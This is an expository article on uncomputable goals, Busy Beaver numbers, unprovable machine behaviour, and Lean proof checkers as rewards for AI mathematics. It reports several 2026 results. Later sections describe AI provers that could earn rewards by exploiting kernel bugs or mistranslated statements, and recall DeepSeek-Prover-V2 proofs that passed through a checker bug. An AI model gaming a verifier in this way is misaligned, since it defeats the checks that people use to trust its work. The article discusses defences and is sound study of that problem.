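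A reviewer of Demski's post objects that the button example is easy only because its probabilities are simple. Suppose a random process chooses a program at the start, and the button is pushed when that program halts. An agent can calculate the probability of a push on any given day. But the probability that a push ever happens is the chance that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. A logical inductor would still give an estimate, but that estimate is not guaranteed to approach the correct value.

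The reviewer also doubts that agents need such goals, and notes that there may be no best policy for pursuing them. Demski replies that a theory of rational preferences should not exclude preferences that people may have. The lamp example somewhat supports Demski, since its goal is easy to state and both acts have a clear value at any credence.

### Putting off a task forever

Goals with no deadline create another difficulty, known as the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a formal model in which naive reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. In a simple version, a new agent takes over the button each day, and all of them want someone to push it eventually. Each follows the rule "leave the button alone if I can prove that a later agent will push it, and otherwise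 push it". Today's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either push the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. Tomorrow's agent proves only true statements.
3. So someone will push the button after today, and I can leave it alone.

Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody pushes the button. If all the agents use the same sound axioms, they cannot prove step 2, because by Löb's theorem, axioms that proved all their own proofs reliable would prove every sentence, including false ones. The agent therefore pushes the button, but it also cannot rely on a similar successor even when that would be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle to trust.

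An agent with credences has no problem with the original button, because any doubt that it will push the button later is a reason to push it now. Demski acknowledges, however, that an agent using a logical inductor could wait forever if waiting had some benefit. Suppose the agent scores 10 for pushing the button, or 20 if a program N has already halted, and −10 for never pushing it. N never halts, but the agent's axioms cannot prove this, and its credence that N halts settles at 0.8. Waiting for N then appears to be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, which is more than 10. The calculation is the same every day, so the agent waits forever and scores −10.

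Demski compares such credences to a belief in non-standard numbers, which is logically consistent, and adds that the system's designers might strongly object to its behaviour. The designers could set a deadline. If the button counts only when the agent pushes it within 1,000 days, the agent has to stop waiting by the last day.

### Unbounded utilities

Expected utility can also fail when utility has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent like AIXI that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a positive lower limit that a program can calculate from the environment's description. For any number m, a program can also find the beginning of some history that guarantees the agent a utility of at least m. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined.

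The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities grow. Run the first n programs in some list on the input 0, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of them outputs. No computable function stays at or above B(n) for all large n, because a program could use that function to output something larger. For each n, some environment gives the agent a utility of at least B(n) and has a probability of at least p(n), where p is a positive computable function. Since 1/p(n) is also computable, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n, and for each of these the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it does not converge.

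If utility has no lower limit either, in the same computable sense, the expected utility is undefined. In both cases, the agent cannot choose between policies by comparing finite expected utilities. An agent that scores 1 for every paperclip it observes can have this problem if there is no limit to how many it might observe.

De Blanc's model defines utility as a function of the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this assumption philosophically questionable, because people care about their families and not only about their perceptions of them. Bounding utility avoids the divergence, and Oesterheld and colleagues do this by keeping rewards between 0 and 1. The lamp agent's expected score is also always finite, because each outcome scores 0 or 10, but no program can compute that expected score for every M.

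## Busy Beaver numbers: from computed to unprovable values, 1962 to 2026

De Blanc's proof uses a function that outgrows everything a program can compute. The best-known function of this kind comes from a contest that the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed in 1962, the Busy Beaver game. The entrants are all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 (the blank) and 1, and each starts on a blank tape. Machines that never halt are out, and the winner is the one that takes the most steps before halting. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps the winner takes. (Radó's own contest counted the 1s left on the tape, but the number of steps has a closer connection to halting.)

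Only finitely many machines have n states, so BB(n) is a definite whole number for every n, and an agent can have the goal of stating it correctly. BB(2) is 6, which a person can check by hand, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215).

### Why no program can keep up

An agent that knew BB(n) could tell whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape. It would run the machine for BB(n) steps, and a machine still running after that would never halt. Any larger number would do just as well. A program that computed BB(n) for every n, or even an upper bound for it, would therefore solve the halting problem. (Starting on a blank tape makes the problem no easier, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.)

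For every computable function f, BB(n) is also greater than f(n) for all large enough n. For each n, there is a machine that writes n on the tape, calculates f(n), and then takes more than f(n) further steps before halting. Writing n takes about one state per binary digit, and the rest takes a fixed number of states, whatever n is. For large n the total is less than n, and adding unused states gives an n-state machine that runs for just as long, so BB(n) must exceed f(n).

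An agent can still eventually settle on BB(n) by running all the n-state machines in parallel and always naming the length of the longest run that has halted so far. Its guess changes only finitely many times, but the agent cannot tell when it has reached the final value. For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the correct value in 1989 with a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody proved that this was the maximum until 2024.

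### The first five values

The first five values, for machines with one to five states, are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes Radó's 1963 remark that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

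The proof came from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous. They had to show that every five-state machine either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. A five-state machine's rule table has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can hold any of 20 instructions or tell the machine to halt, so there are 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 17 trillion, possible machines.

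Many of these differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. The proof therefore starts each machine with an almost empty table and adds a rule only when the machine reaches a step that has none, trying every possible rule at that point. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

The collaboration then wrote deciders, programs that each determine whether the machines in some family halt. No decider can work for all machines, but several together can cover a finite list. Most deciders look for a set of situations, where a situation is the machine's state, its tape and its position on the tape. The set must include the starting situation, no step may lead out of it, and it must contain no halting situation. A machine with such a set never halts. For the two-rule machine described at the start, one such set consists of every situation in which the current square and all the squares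 to its right are blank.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into an endless repeating pattern. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines.

A contributor known as mxdys assembled the complete proof in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq, and released it in 2024. Machine checking matters because a proof with so many cases is easy to get wrong. For the four-state proof, Brady had examined the last machines through printouts and reported that none would stop, as "determined to the author's satisfaction". Coq checked that the five-state proof covers every machine, and it also confirmed Brady's result. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, this proof could be carried out in ZF.

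### Six states

With one more state, the agent can no longer write down the answer in ordinary notation. Let 10↑↑k stand for a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that shows

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.

This describes the last of three towers of tens. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the number the first stands for, and the third has as many tens as the number the second stands for. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. The agent would have to name BB(6) indirectly, for instance as "the number of steps this machine takes".

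Shawn Ligocki, another contributor, explained the jump in size in a comment on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. The record machines for five and six states repeatedly apply a function to a number, then halt or continue depending on a remainder. In the five-state winner, that function is roughly multiplication. In the six-state record holder of 2022 it is exponentiation, and in the current one it produces towers of exponents.

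A six-state machine that runs longer before halting would refute the claim that the current record is BB(6). Proving the claim would require showing that no other six-state machine halts later. Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* counted 1,618 undecided machines in October 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 remained on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), names the growing use of AI systems as a large factor in September's fall from 964 to 797.

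### Antihydra

Some of the remaining machines follow a simple rule whose outcome nobody knows how to prove. Contributors call them cryptids. The most famous is Antihydra, which mxdys came across in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program that halts if and only if the machine does:

1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
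3. Halt if the counter is at −1.
4. Otherwise add half the number to itself, rounding the half down, and return to step 2.

The number goes through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, while the counter goes through 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, more than two thirds of the numbers so far have been odd.

Suppose that M, the lamp agent's program, is Antihydra. The agent has no proof either way, but it can model the counter as a random walk. In this model, each number is even or odd with probability one half, independently of the others. Let P(k) be the probability that the counter ever reaches −1 if it is now at k. The next step takes it to k − 1 or to k + 2, so

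P(k) = ½P(k − 1) + ½P(k + 2).

For x<sup>k</sup> to be a solution, x must satisfy x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, which factors into (x − 1)(x² + x − 1) = 0. The counter rises by one half per step on average, so P(k) must approach 0 as k grows. The only root that allows this is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. P(−1) = 1, so P(k) = x<sup>k+1</sup>.

| Times the rule has been applied | Counter | Chance of halting in the model | Better lamp position |
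|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 | On |
| 7 | 11 | 0.003 | On |
| 2<sup>38</sup> (about 275 billion) | Above 2<sup>37</sup> | Below 3 × 10<sup>−28,723,042,565</sup> | On |

The last row shows the furthest anyone has run the rule, when the number has about 48 billion digits. Because the counter can fall by only 1 with each application, Antihydra cannot halt during the next 137 billion applications. To predict whether it halts after that, the agent has to rely on the model.

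The model assumes that odd and even numbers keep turning up as they would in coin tosses, although each number actually determines the next. Whether they do is closely related to Kurt Mahler's problem about the powers of 3/2, which has been open for decades. Even a proof that half the numbers are odd in the long run would not be enough by itself, because a very long stretch of mostly odd numbers could still occur at some finite stage.

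The agent's credence that Antihydra halts should therefore be much higher than the figure in the table. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to some hidden regularity that eventually makes nearly all the numbers odd. Its credence in halting is then about one in a million, because the random-walk figure is negligible by comparison. The five-state machine that was chaotic for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps and then began to repeat is a reason not to dismiss such possibilities. This makes no difference for the ordinary lamp, since "on" is worth almost 10 either way, but it would matter if the agent lost a billion points for being wrong.

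Antihydra was still unsolved at the end of October 2026, and on 21 November BusyBeaverWiki described it as an obstacle to finding BB(6). A proof of BB(6)'s value would also settle whether Antihydra halts, because a six-state machine still running after BB(6) steps never halts.

Similar models suggest that several other cryptids do halt, perhaps after more steps than the current record. One machine's outcome is less certain, with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. If it doesn't halt, it should end up repeating a pattern forever as it moves along the tape. An agent whose lamp has to match that machine should turn the lamp on, for an expected score of 6.

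### Famous conjectures as small machines

Programmers have also built machines to test particular conjectures. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and whose behaviour has been checked in Lean. In October 2026 Google DeepMind produced one with 21 states. In principle, an agent that knew BB(21) could settle the conjecture by running this machine for BB(21) steps, though no physical computer could run it that long.

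Other machines are no longer open cases. In 1965, James Randels described one that would halt only if Fermat's last theorem were false, and Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never halts. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis likewise settled the machines that search for a counterexample to it, the smallest of which has 95 states. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof compiled in Lean within hours. All these machines were hard to settle, but the proofs needed only ordinary axioms.

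### Machines that search for a contradiction in set theory

If ZFC, the ordinary axiom system for mathematics, is consistent, it cannot prove that a search for contradictions in ZFC never halts. A Turing machine that carries out this search directly might need millions of states, so the hard part is making the machine small.

In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle. It had 7,918 states, which they soon reduced to 7,910. The machine tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published the proof that set theory can neither prove nor refute the statement. Later that month Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state machine that instead searches directly for a contradiction in set theory.

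Progress was then slow until 2025, when Andrew Wade reached 432 states. Wade's machine leaves out one of the axioms, regularity, because ZF is consistent exactly if it is consistent without that axiom. On 5 September 2026 a user of a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026), asked AI companies to spend money on finding smaller machines. On 22 September a user named Mira announced a 387-state machine found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month Mira had reduced it to 256. BusyBeaverWiki keeps a table of records, which includes these:

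| States | Date | Discoverer | Part played by AI | Proof checked in Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | None listed | No |
| 748 | May 2016 | O'Rear | None listed | No |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None listed | No |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Wade | None listed | No |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None listed | No |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT in the search, Claude in the formal proof | Yes |
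| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT in the search, GPT and Claude in the formal proof | Yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude in the formal proof | Yes |

Rocq checks that the machine halts if and only if set theory is inconsistent. This equivalence is easy to get wrong in a table of a few hundred rules that was not written to be readable. The check does not establish whether set theory is consistent.

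Peano arithmetic cannot settle the 215-state machine either, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Weaker theories can give smaller machines. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer passed on news of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra helped find the machine, and Claude wrote the proof in Lean. It does not improve the record for ZFC, because ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

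### Why knowing the value would prove consistency

Suppose that ZFC proved "BB(215) = b" for some particular number b. It could then prove its own consistency:

1. Run the 215-state machine for b steps. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running, and ZFC can verify this by calculation. The calculation would be absurdly long, but it is finite.
2. No 215-state machine halts after more than b steps, so this one never halts.
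3. The machine would halt if there were a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, so there is no such proof.

If ZFC is consistent, Gödel's theorem rules this out, so ZFC cannot prove any value for BB(215). The argument needs only a number at least as large as BB(215), so ZFC cannot prove any upper bound either. It can still prove lower bounds by simulating machines that halt.

Glazer has checked in Peano arithmetic that the 215-state machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Adding the true statement "BB(215) = b" to Peano arithmetic would therefore be enough to prove that ZFC is consistent, which neither Peano arithmetic nor ZFC can prove on its own.

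Friedman gave an exact condition for provability in a comment on Aaronson's post *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. ZFC proves a value for BB(n) if and only if, for every machine with at most n states that never halts, ZFC proves that it never halts. If ZFC proves a value, any machine still running after that many steps never halts, and ZFC can prove which machines those are. Conversely, if ZFC proves that each non-halting machine never halts, it can also verify the run of every machine that halts, and so prove which run is longest. So if ZFC cannot prove the value for some n, it cannot prove the value for any larger n.

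Stronger axioms can raise this threshold but not remove it, because every sound set of axioms that a program can list fails to determine the nth Busy Beaver number from some n onward. A suitable large cardinal axiom settles whether the 215-state machine halts. But in February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that ZFC cannot prove halts or runs forever, even with an added axiom asserting that there are arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals.

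### Where unprovability begins

The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is somewhere from 6 to 215. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that of BB(10). After the new lower bound for BB(6) in 2025, he wondered whether the threshold for ZFC might be as low as 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why, he replied, "Truthfully I have no idea", but he thought that any earlier estimate should be lowered.

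The long runs are weak evidence for this, since only machines that never halt can have behavior that ZFC cannot settle. But they do show that six states are enough for surprisingly intricate calculations, which makes it more plausible that a few more would be enough for a machine ZFC cannot settle. The fall from 7,910 states to 215 also shows that the known upper limits have depended on the skill of the builders. Nobody has found a logical reason why such machines should need hundreds of states.

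If Aaronson is right about n = 20, an agent's goal can depend on a question that ZFC cannot settle about a machine with only 40 rules. The conjecture requires only one such machine and does not suggest that they are common. Of the 181 million five-state machines, only 13 needed individual proofs. An agent might also never recognise such a machine, because proving that ZFC cannot settle a question requires assumptions beyond ZFC.

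Stating BB(n) is much harder than setting a lamp for one machine, because an error about any one n-state machine can make the answer wrong. Even at n = 215, though, an agent can act on the goal. It can name the longest halting run known so far, which is better than naming a shorter one that is certainly wrong, and it can search for a longer one. If the goal also requires a proof in ZFC, an agent that accepts that ZFC is consistent knows that it cannot succeed.

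## Proof checkers as reward signals for open problems, up to 2026

Requiring a proof makes a goal harder to achieve but easier to check. No program can score the lamp agent correctly for every M, but a program can test any finished proof that M never halts. AI developers use this kind of test as a reward when they train systems to do mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day because it had passed such a test, before anyone had understood it.

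### From a statement to a reward

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

To set a problem, someone writes a statement in Lean's formal language and leaves a placeholder where the proof should go. In a toy problem from de Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an agent must give a number and prove that it is greater than 37. It can answer with 38 and a one-line proof. Lean expands the agent's text into a proof with every step written out. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks each step against Lean's logical rules. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

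The agent may find the proof in any way, including by guessing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, which a small trusted program can check no matter who produced it. A developer therefore needs to trust only Lean's kernel and the formal statement, not the AI system.

### What the reward measures

The reward depends on whether Lean's logic proves S, not on whether S is true. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, an alternative to set theory. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that ZFC can be translated into a logic of this kind, and that a version of the logic can be translated back into ZFC with extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals. Lean is strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent, so an agent could in principle earn a reward for proving that the 215-state machine never halts. If Lean's logic is consistent, the agent could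 not earn a reward for proving the same of a machine that searches that logic for a contradiction.

Suppose a developer pays 1 for an accepted proof of either "M halts" or "M never halts".

| Case | Reward for a proof | Lamp position that scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| M halts | 1, once the agent finds a proof | Off |
| M never halts, and Lean can prove it | 1, once the agent finds a proof | On |
| M never halts, but Lean cannot prove it | Always 0 | On |

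In the last case, neither answer ever earns a reward. The agent sees the same thing when a proof exists but is very hard to find, because every failed attempt earns zero in both cases. No general method can tell the two apart. If the agent learned that its axioms can neither prove nor disprove that M halts, it would have no reason to keep searching for a proof, but it would know that the lamp should be on.

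### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using a proof checker as a reward signal. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* describes the proof checker Lean as the scaffolding for a game that AI could play. A position is a list of what remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a command such as "use induction on n", and Lean returns either the new list or an error message. The agent wins when the list is empty.

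AlphaProof has a neural network that suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many sequences of tactics. If a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so it needs an estimate of how hard the hardest part is. The network then learns from the proofs the search finds, which helps the next search solve harder problems.

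DeepMind obtained millions of practice problems by having a language model translate mathematical problems from natural language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them before returning to the original.

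At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes. The comparison with contestants favors the systems because they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

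### Learning when almost every attempt fails

The reward is sparse, meaning an agent rarely receives it. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, the agent learns nothing about which attempts came closest. Practice problems of varied difficulty help because the agent can solve some from the start and work up to others.

Dividing a proof into parts also helps. Suppose a proof has ten parts, and an agent gets each part right in one attempt out of ten. Writing the whole proof at once would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts, but if the kernel checks each part separately, the agent needs about ten attempts per part, or 100 in all. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned partly from proofs that a larger model had divided this way. It solved 88.9% of a standard set of competition problems, according to de Moura's slides.

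Both methods can fail on an open problem. The agent may choose parts that are false or as hard as the original, and success on variants does not guarantee success on the problem itself. For example, if a kernel accepted only proofs in Peano arithmetic, an agent could earn a reward for any single case of Goodstein's theorem, but never for the theorem itself.

### From competitions to open problems

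Other companies soon built on Lean. At the 2025 olympiad, Harmonic's system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. According to Lean's own timeline, a system from the startup Axiom solved eight of the twelve problems in that December's Putnam, an American university competition, while the competition was still running. In his slides, de Moura credits Axiom with all twelve. In early 2026, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years. The Simons Foundation reports that this took just over 80 minutes of computing.

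AI systems also became much better at translating existing proofs into Lean. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, recalls that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. A system that can do this can look for an argument in ordinary mathematical language and then translate it into Lean. Lean's kernel then checks the finished proof, whether or not the developer also used the kernel as a reward in training.

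On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, along with a Lean proof. The proof shows that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, the equations of its flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released related results. Tao (2026) reports that they proved blowup for several fluid equations with a smooth force, also with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster held back another result because Lean had not finished checking it. It describes Lean as a new kind of time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before writing a readable paper.

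### When the formal statement is not the intended one

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Suppose someone writes Fermat's last theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An agent rewarded only for a proof would earn nothing, while one rewarded for a proof or a refutation would earn its reward immediately without addressing the intended theorem.

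An error can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a theorem mistakenly assumes that a number n is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows, and a short proof earns the full reward. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, warned that such contradictory assumptions can make a proof look convincing when it proves nothing useful. In the discussion that followed, Boris Alexeev called mistranslated statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

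Reading the statement carefully is the obvious remedy, but some statements are very long. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Axiom's theorem classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the fact that Axiom's system could prove the theorem the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a complete classification, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A proof would not provide this evidence if the likely mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

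A correct formal statement may also be weaker than the theorem a paper announces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came "with a Lean proof" could easily be misled.

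The written and formal proofs may also differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that the written argument is correct.

Even a precise official statement can leave out what some people wanted. The rules of the Navier–Stokes prize allow a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's theorem fits them. Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force had to wait until 20 November, when Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used a computer to construct an approximate solution that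 repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists near it.

### When the checker is wrong

Errors in the kernel are rarer but more serious. If a kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent could then collect its reward for a statement S, for its negation, and for statements that are independent of the axioms.

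On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the bug was in the program implementing Lean's logic, not in the logic itself. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

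An independently written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival system Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also argued that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels. De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then helped to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. These cases weaken Paulson's objection to independent checkers, though they came from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from a mathematician's proof.

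If a reward depends on the kernel, an agent may learn to exploit the kernel's bugs instead of proving theorems. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, treats this worry as theoretical so far, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, only publicity stunts designed to look that way. However, a contributor to Rute's discussion recalls that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025 were false. A bug outside the kernel had let a failed step pass without a warning, although a routine check of the proof's assumptions would have exposed the gap. The model did not need to look for a bug on purpose, since training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

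Lean's developers responded with better tools for checking both the statement and the proof. A program called Comparator takes a trusted file that contains only the statement and checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with its own correctness proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the correctness proof guarantees that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one if it runs as written.

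The guarantee assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Lean's official kernel also checked con-leche's correctness proof, so the guarantee partly depends on that kernel. De Moura thinks the remaining risk lies mainly in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second checker, con-ron, in another programming language, and to prove that con-ron follows the same method. The extra safety takes little time, as con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

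### Certifying the Riemann proof

The largest test of these tools came a month later, on 20 November, when Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. He had been working on it with Claude since early October, adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

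The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which assigns a complex number to each complex number s other than 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib states this formally in a single line. It excludes s = 1 because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary one there.

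Eight days before the release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities used those questions to certify the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
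| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked from an exported file containing only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) describes the first day's checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported file was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five of the proof's files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older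 versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process one definition and gave no verdict, but a newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof.

The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. One of the three standard axioms it relies on is the axiom of choice, and the other two govern when Lean treats statements or objects as equal.

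The communities expressed full confidence in the result, and the evidence supports them. A false proof would have to exploit errors in several separately written programs at once, including one that has been proved correct. The statement was also fixed, and experts had examined it, before the proof existed. This is a great advantage over problems such as the Hodge conjecture, where a proof might come with thousands of lines of new definitions. An agent whose lamp had to match the truth of the Riemann hypothesis could set it without reading any of the 17 million lines.

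### A proof that nobody has understood

Many mathematicians want more than this from a proof. Tao ranks the three results that Alpöge and his collaborators released on 20 November by how well people understand them. First is a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. The Navier–Stokes proof is second, with a clear strategy but no proper write-up yet. The Riemann proof is last because it exists only in Lean. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of connections between number theory and other fields.

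In a post five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem matters little for practical uses such as weather forecasting, which already have good methods, and is valuable largely for the ideas people develop while working on it. He feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about translating all known mathematics into Lean. They support the project but expect rushing it to do lasting damage.

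A proof checker's kernel gives the same reward, 1, to a two-page proof that explains why a theorem is true and to a 17-million-line proof that nobody can follow. Training on that reward alone therefore gives a system no incentive to explain its proofs. A developer could deduct points for length, but a short proof can still be obscure. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who advises Lean's developers, told the Simons Foundation that journals consider both whether a result is correct and whether it is interesting, while Lean checks only correctness.

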